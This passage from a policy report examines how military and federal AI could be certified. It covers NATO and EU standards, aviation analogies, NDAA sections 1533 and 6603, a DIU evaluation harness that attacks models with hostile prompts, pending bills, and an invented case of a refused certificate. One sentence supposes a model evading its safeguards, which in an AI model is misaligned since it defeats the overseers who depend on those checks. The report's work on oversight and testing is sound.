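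NATO does not appear to have published the standard. JSP 936 described the board as still developing it in November 2024. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for a recommended baseline of good practice in testing and certification, which suggests that the work was at an early stage. NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, describes the board but mentions no finished standard. NATO may have an internal version, but companies cannot get certified to a standard they have no access to.

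According to NATO, its own bodies will have to comply with the standard once the board issues it, but member countries may choose whether to use it. It will be a "process standard". Complying with it, like holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would show that an organisation manages its AI work properly, but not how many vehicles a recogniser misses. That could still help an ally learn how another country prepared its data, but the ally would have to ask for the test results separately.

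### The EU AI Act and its late standards

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so a company that sells its military image recogniser to a civilian police force may have to comply for that use. The Act does not require a European army to test a targeting aid, but DoD could still study the Act as a model.

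The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk civilian AI, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Many companies will assess their own products, and national authorities can order corrections, withdraw a product from the market or impose fines.

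The standards are late here as well. CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for formal comment until that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow.

The Act also allows a form of advance approval. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the company specified in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment. Like the FDA's plans, this suits a single-purpose system better than a chatbot whose vendor replaces the whole model.

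### What transfers to military and federal AI

The most useful idea to borrow is that the amount of evidence required should depend on the consequences of failure. DO-178C, MIL-STD-882E and JSP 936 all work this way. A tool that sorts maintenance records would need a quick check, while one that recommends targets would need independent testing and a senior official's signature. This approach would answer much of the objection that certification puts harmless office software through a process designed for weapons.

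DoD could also turn guidance into a rule the way aviation does, by making the requirement binding and accepting a committee's method as one way to meet it. The rule can then last for decades while the methods improve. That advantage disappears if the regulator waits for a committee that keeps missing its deadlines, so DoD would need its own interim test.

Traceability transfers only partly to AI. Nobody can trace a recogniser's answer to a line in its requirements, but engineers can record which data, model version and test results belong to each release. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, describes a framework that produces a new, dated assurance record with each software patch, though such a record would not predict the next failure.

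Aviation regulators' trust in a good development process is harder to transfer to AI. They accept evidence of such a process for conventional software because decades of flying have shown that this software rarely fails. AI has no comparable history, so for now an agency needs measured results for each use as well as a well-run process.

Civil aviation also improves because its failures are hard to miss. A crash leaves wreckage, and investigators publish what they find. But if a targeting aid picks out the wrong truck, the strike may destroy the evidence, and the unit may record it as a success. A military that copied aviation's certification without a way to discover such errors would keep recertifying systems that were getting people killed.

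## The institutions that could set and enforce standards

To certify the vehicle-marking program, someone would have to choose a pass mark, collect hidden test images, decide whether each version has passed, and find out when a certified version marks the wrong truck. DoD already has people who could do most of this work. Congress and the President have each ordered parts of it, but neither has assigned all of it.

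### Eight functions

| Function | What it involves | Who should not control it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Choosing the property, conditions, pass mark and confidence level | Vendors |
| Building tests | Collecting hidden test cases and writing scoring rules | Vendors and the office buying the system |
| Accrediting assessors | Checking that laboratories are competent | The laboratories and their customers |
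| Certifying | Deciding whether a particular version has passed | Vendors and the office buying the system |
| Controlling waivers | Deciding when a unit may use a system without a certificate | The certifier and the office buying the system |
| Investigating incidents | Finding out why a system failed in use | The certifier, the buyer and the vendor |
| Retesting after changes | Deciding which changes need a new test, and running it | Vendors and the office buying the system |
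| Paying | Funding staff, laboratories and test data | Anyone who gains from a weak test |

One body can write the standard, build the tests, issue the certificates and order retests. This requires fewer of the scarce experts, and people who have to apply a standard soon learn where it is vague. But they may bend it for a product they like, so they should publish the pass mark before anyone submits a system. They also need to work outside the office buying the system, as DoD's airworthiness engineers do, because a refusal will delay that office's programme.

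Accreditation matters once outside laboratories do the testing. If five laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a defective program, a vendor that tries all five and reports only its best result has a 23% chance of a pass (1 − 0.95⁵). The certifier should therefore assign the laboratory. The accrediting body can check laboratories by sending them programs with known defects. Accreditation may soon be urgent for frontier models, because developers can pick lenient auditors if nobody accredits them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

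The official who grants waivers decides whether a unit needs a program badly enough to use it even though it failed certification. If the certifiers also made that decision, they would come under pressure to grant a waiver whenever they wanted to refuse a certificate.

Congress has already tightened the rules for one kind of waiver. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, DoD must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The notice must be unclassified, though DoD may attach a classified annex, and must state the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length. The rule doesn't cover waivers of the AI testing manual.

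Incident investigators need the most independence, because the standard itself may have caused the failure. In American civil aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and is separate from the FAA, so its investigators can criticise the FAA without criticising their own work.

A certifier won't stay independent if the people it evaluates control its budget. Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff with a memorandum, although the office's legal duties stayed the same. Congress could give a certifier its own budget line, or each programme could pay a fixed fee into a common fund so that no laboratory depends on one customer.

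### Section 1533 and its missing consequence

Congress came closest to creating such a system in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (ETO AGORA, 2025) orders DoD to set up a cross-functional team, led by CDAO, to write a standardised framework for assessing AI models.

The framework must include:

- standards for how well models perform
- requirements for documenting how developers built them
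- test procedures
- compliance with ethical principles
- methods for assessing models and time periods for validating them
- security requirements
- procedures for reusing other agencies' assessments

The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use and design a process for approving uses of AI. On paper, the team's duties cover writing the standard, building tests and much of certification. The validation periods could also provide for retesting.

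DoD had until 1 June 2026 to establish the team. By 1 January 2027 it must name "functional leads", organisations responsible for AI in particular subject areas. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and DoD must finish assessing all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. The team ends on 31 December 2030, and DoD must choose a successor six months before that.

To count as major, an AI system must meet three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. It must have at least 500 DoD users each year. It must also support military operations, training or planning, or the department's ordinary functions such as human resources. Systems still in research or testing don't count.

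The brigade's planning chatbot would probably qualify if thousands of other staff use the same service, but a target recogniser on a small drone with 60 trained operators would not, even though its mistakes could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues also object that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. Requiring a minimum number of users keeps the workload manageable, but Congress could have added every system that helps select targets, however few people use it.

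The section sets no performance thresholds. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because numbers in a statute go out of date and are hard to change. But Congress could have ordered the team to set them. Either a pass mark for each use or a page of general aims would seem to count as "standards for the performance" of models.

The most serious omission in section 1533 is that it sets no consequence for failing an assessment. DoD could find that a targeting aid falls short of the team's own standard and keep using it without violating the section. The team could fix this by making a passed assessment a condition of approval. But that condition would be department policy rather than law, so the Barrier Removal Board could waive it.

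The team is also not very independent. CDAO, which leads it, is under orders to get new models to users within 30 days of release. The law names the officials in charge of buying for each military department as members but not DOT&E, though the Secretary may add other offices. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, expected that the framework might emphasize safety less than the statute suggests, because DoD's strategy accepts more risk.

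It is unclear whether the team exists. DoD does not appear to have announced it as of 5 December 2026. GAO's October report named three CDAO offices with significant roles in Responsible AI, and the team was not one of them. That is weak evidence that the team does not exist, because a list of CDAO's own offices might omit a team drawn from across the department.

Congress may know more, since DoD must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step. But if DoD never set up the team, no briefing on it would be due, even after the deadline for setting it up had passed. A fixed briefing date would have been better, because DoD would then have to explain a delay.

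### Who is building the tests

The President also ordered work on testing in NSPM-11, including the standardised test methods, which were due on 3 October 2026. They must cover "conformity verification", which presumably means checks against a standard, and the upkeep of high-security AI systems. The governance policy for national security systems was due on 3 September and must include reporting requirements. A plan for computing facilities was due the same day and should provide for an AI test range, but the range has no deadline and depends on funding.

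None of the three appears to be public. The methods might have been on time, because 3 October was the deadline for submitting them for review, not for publishing them. The absence of the governance policy is harder to excuse, because the order was to issue it and agencies cannot follow a policy they haven't received, though they may have received a restricted version.

Intelligence agencies have a separate mandate. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* (ETO AGORA) requires the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk. These must include benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks) for common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. The officer must also set standards for secure computing facilities where agencies can test models before buying them.

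Section 6603 could produce the kind of test the vehicle-marking program needs, but it has no deadline and does not apply outside the intelligence community. If an intelligence agency and an army brigade bought the same program, only the agency's copy would come under these standards. Like section 1533, the provision sets no consequence for a model that does badly.

The software to run such tests may come from Mystic Depot, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In March 2026 they invited companies to build an "evaluation harness", software that connects to an AI model, gives it tasks and records the scores. The harness must work on unclassified and classified networks, including those cut off from the internet, simulate failing communications, and automatically attack models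 with hostile prompts, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026).

The government also wants its own benchmarks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) reports that these must resist gaming and use openly available models to set a baseline. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, adds that testers should check whether people working with AI do better than either people or AI alone. A model could score well alone and still fail this comparison if it slows users down or leads them to accept its errors.

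The project could replace vendors' own scores with results that buyers can compare. It also calls for defining a good score, which DoD's testing manual doesn't do. But the harness can't make that score an acceptance criterion, because that requires someone to forbid the use of systems that score lower.

DIU asked that the harness give no vendor or type of model a systematic advantage. The government could guarantee this more easily if it owned the test questions and hired a company only to write the software. Proposals were due on 24 March, 13 days after the announcement, and DIU does not appear to have announced a contract since.

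NIST has moved faster. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency would grade models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds.

DoD and the intelligence agencies could soon have three sets of test methods: one from the section 1533 team, one under NSPM-11 and one under section 6603. A vendor that sells object recognition to both DoD and the intelligence agencies might have to pass similar tests twice. Section 1533 partly addresses this by requiring procedures for reusing other agencies' assessments. Agencies could share test results but set different pass marks, because an analyst searching old images can tolerate more errors than a drone crew.

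### Proposals and pending bills

Two think tanks have proposed ways to improve testing inside DoD. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the offices in charge of Responsible AI policy work with engineers to turn principles into measures that testers can assess. It also calls for shared, validated simulation tools, so that programmes don't each build their own. It would have contracts require vendors to disclose which parts of a system use AI that is hard to test or maintain. Disclosure would help in cases like GSA's, where a vendor added a chatbot to building-maintenance software without being asked.

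CNAS wants programme offices to keep revising their performance metrics with testers and operators. That makes sense during development, because a technical score may turn out to be a poor predictor of success in the field. For certification, though, the office would have to stop revising the metrics before the deciding test. Otherwise, it could pick whichever metric made the system look best.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a central collection of benchmarks under CDAO, standard safety thresholds, and tests both before DoD awards a contract and after deployment. The proposal is weak on independence and funding. The unit that would attack models to find weaknesses would sit within CDAO, which is also responsible for fielding them quickly. The proposal would add $10 million to an existing $10 million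 budget, but it estimates that benchmarking one advanced model can cost millions. Even at $1 million each, the new money would pay for only ten tests, just over one for each of the eight vendors on DoD's most secret networks.

The three main bills on frontier AI in Congress would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the original version let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" and provided for civil and criminal penalties. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. An assessor could therefore be independent and competent but have no agreed standard for deciding whether a company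 passes.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and it also relies on independent assessors. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set standards, its evaluators would work inside AI companies to test models against those standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Giving the government all three roles is reasonable because it does not sell the models, although it does buy them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

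These three bills would regulate the companies that develop frontier models, and would affect the government's own use of AI only indirectly. The brigade's chatbot might run on a model that had passed a national safety test, but the test would not show whether the chatbot confuses two villages in an order. A small target recogniser is not a frontier model, so the bills would probably not cover it.

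A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would cover companies with DoD AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and material weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days. At least every 90 days, they would also have to "certify" that their information was still accurate and complete. This certification would come from the company itself rather than an independent body, and would cover its reports, not its models. But investigators could learn from the reports that a model had evaded its safeguards elsewhere before it did so on a military network.

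The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could do more for military systems, since the Senate committee's draft covers test criteria and incident records. The Arms Control Association reports that the House bill is less specific on weapons but would create a programme to track and fix AI failures across DoD. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee's version also contained a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models. Faster approval and better incident reports would work well together if the reports could lead to approval being withdrawn.

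| Proposal | Functions it covers | Does it reach the government's own use? |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Standards and shared test tools | Yes, at DoD |
| Federation of American Scientists | Standards, tests, retesting and some funding | Yes, at DoD |
| FRONTIER Act | Accreditation, incident reports and power to block a model | Indirectly |
| MONITOR Act | Certification, using independent assessors | Indirectly |
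| SAFE AI Act | Standards, tests and certification | Indirectly |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Incident reports | Yes, through DoD's largest AI suppliers |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Test criteria and incident records | Yes, for military AI |
| House defence bill | Incident reports | Yes, across DoD |

None of these proposals is law. The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter controls on chip exports to the year-end bill, so its contents could still change. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions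 that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

### A refused certificate

An update to the vehicle-marking program shows how the functions could work together (the standard and results are invented). The published standard requires the program to miss fewer than 1% of vehicles in clear weather and fewer than 5% in snow, and limits false alarms. A vendor may submit two versions a year. To keep the yearly chance of certifying a program that doesn't meet these requirements at about 5%, the standard allows a 2.5% chance for each version. To pass, the program may therefore miss at most one of 555 vehicles in clear weather and at most four of 202 in snow.

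Version 7 is certified, and the brigade uses it every day. The vendor now submits version 8, retrained to spot vehicles under camouflage nets. The certifier assigns an accredited laboratory, which records a digital fingerprint of the software so that nobody can swap the files later. The laboratory then runs version 8 on images the vendor has never seen. Analysts who don't work for the vendor or the programme office settle doubtful cases.

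Version 8 finds all 555 vehicles in clear weather and stays within the limit on false alarms. In snow, it misses ten of 202, which fails the standard, although the vendor objects that 4.95% is below 5%. The standard requires confidence that the true rate is below 5%, and a program that really misses 7% of vehicles in snow would miss ten or fewer in this test about one time in six. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, because if version 8 really missed only 2%, it would miss ten or more in this test less than 1% of the time.

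On Thursday the certifier refuses to certify version 8. It tells the vendor that this version failed in snow but keeps the images secret. Version 7 is still certified, so the brigade can keep using it. The certifier also declines to issue a certificate for clear weather only, because the vendor could then choose the conditions after seeing the results.

A commander in a desert still wants version 8 because the enemy there hides vehicles under nets. A senior official outside the programme signs a 60-day waiver for that unit alone and reports it to Congress. The waiver is probably a good decision, since snow is not a concern there, and the official's name and the end date are on record. The vendor has one more attempt that year, on new images.

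Under DoD's current testing manual, the programme office could have run the same test, decided afterwards that "about 5%" was good enough, and sent version 8 to every unit.

### Capture, delay, false assurance and secrecy

Vendors know their models better than anyone, so a certifier will need their advice and may come to depend on it. A large vendor could push for paperwork requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, or for tests that favor its own product. Assessors who hope to work for a vendor also have a reason to assess it leniently.

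The best protection against vendor influence is to let vendors advise on how to measure a property but not on how many failures to accept. The common fund for test fees would also help small companies, if fees rose with the size of the contract. Some risk would remain, because DoD has few AI experts without ties to the industry. But vendors already choose which test scores to show buyers, so even an imperfect certifier would probably reduce their influence.

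The military can also capture the people who test its systems. The National Law Review reports that the Senate committee's bill would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. Because the testers would work for the command that wants to field the systems, an outside body such as DOT&E would need to confirm their results.

Supporters of faster adoption object that all these steps take time. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, also said in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the schedules of DoD's 2025 contracts with four frontier AI companies. For a new weapon or a chatbot with many uses, certification would probably cause real delay.

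An update to a narrow system is different, because the laboratory already has the test and the old version stays in use. In the example, the decision took four days. A deadline for the certifier would prevent a backlog from becoming an unofficial ban. If the certifier misses the deadline, the update should not be approved automatically, because an understaffed certifier would then approve systems it had not reviewed. Emergency waivers can cover cases where four days is too long.

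A more serious objection is false assurance, because a bad certificate can do more harm than none. Analysts may check the work of a program they know is untested, but may stop checking once it is certified. Khlaaf argued that the four companies' commercial models would likely not meet the usual defence thresholds for critical military uses. If so, an honest certifier would refuse many popular products, and officials would press it to lower the threshold or certify something easier.

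A certificate should state its limits where users will see them, for example "clear weather and snow only, not tested at night". Analysts can recheck a random sample of images from real missions every month, and the certifier can suspend the certificate if the program misses too many vehicles. These checks would catch a gradual decline but might miss a rare disaster. If testers can't measure the property being certified, the certifier should refuse to issue a certificate.

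Secrecy limits what outsiders can check, since DoD can't publish a program's weaknesses and vendors want to protect their models. But the certifier can publish the test method and the number of certificates it grants and refuses, and keep the images and detailed scores secret. Laboratory staff with security clearances can do the testing, and congressional committees can see the classified results. Section 1061 already divides information this way for waivers on autonomous weapons.
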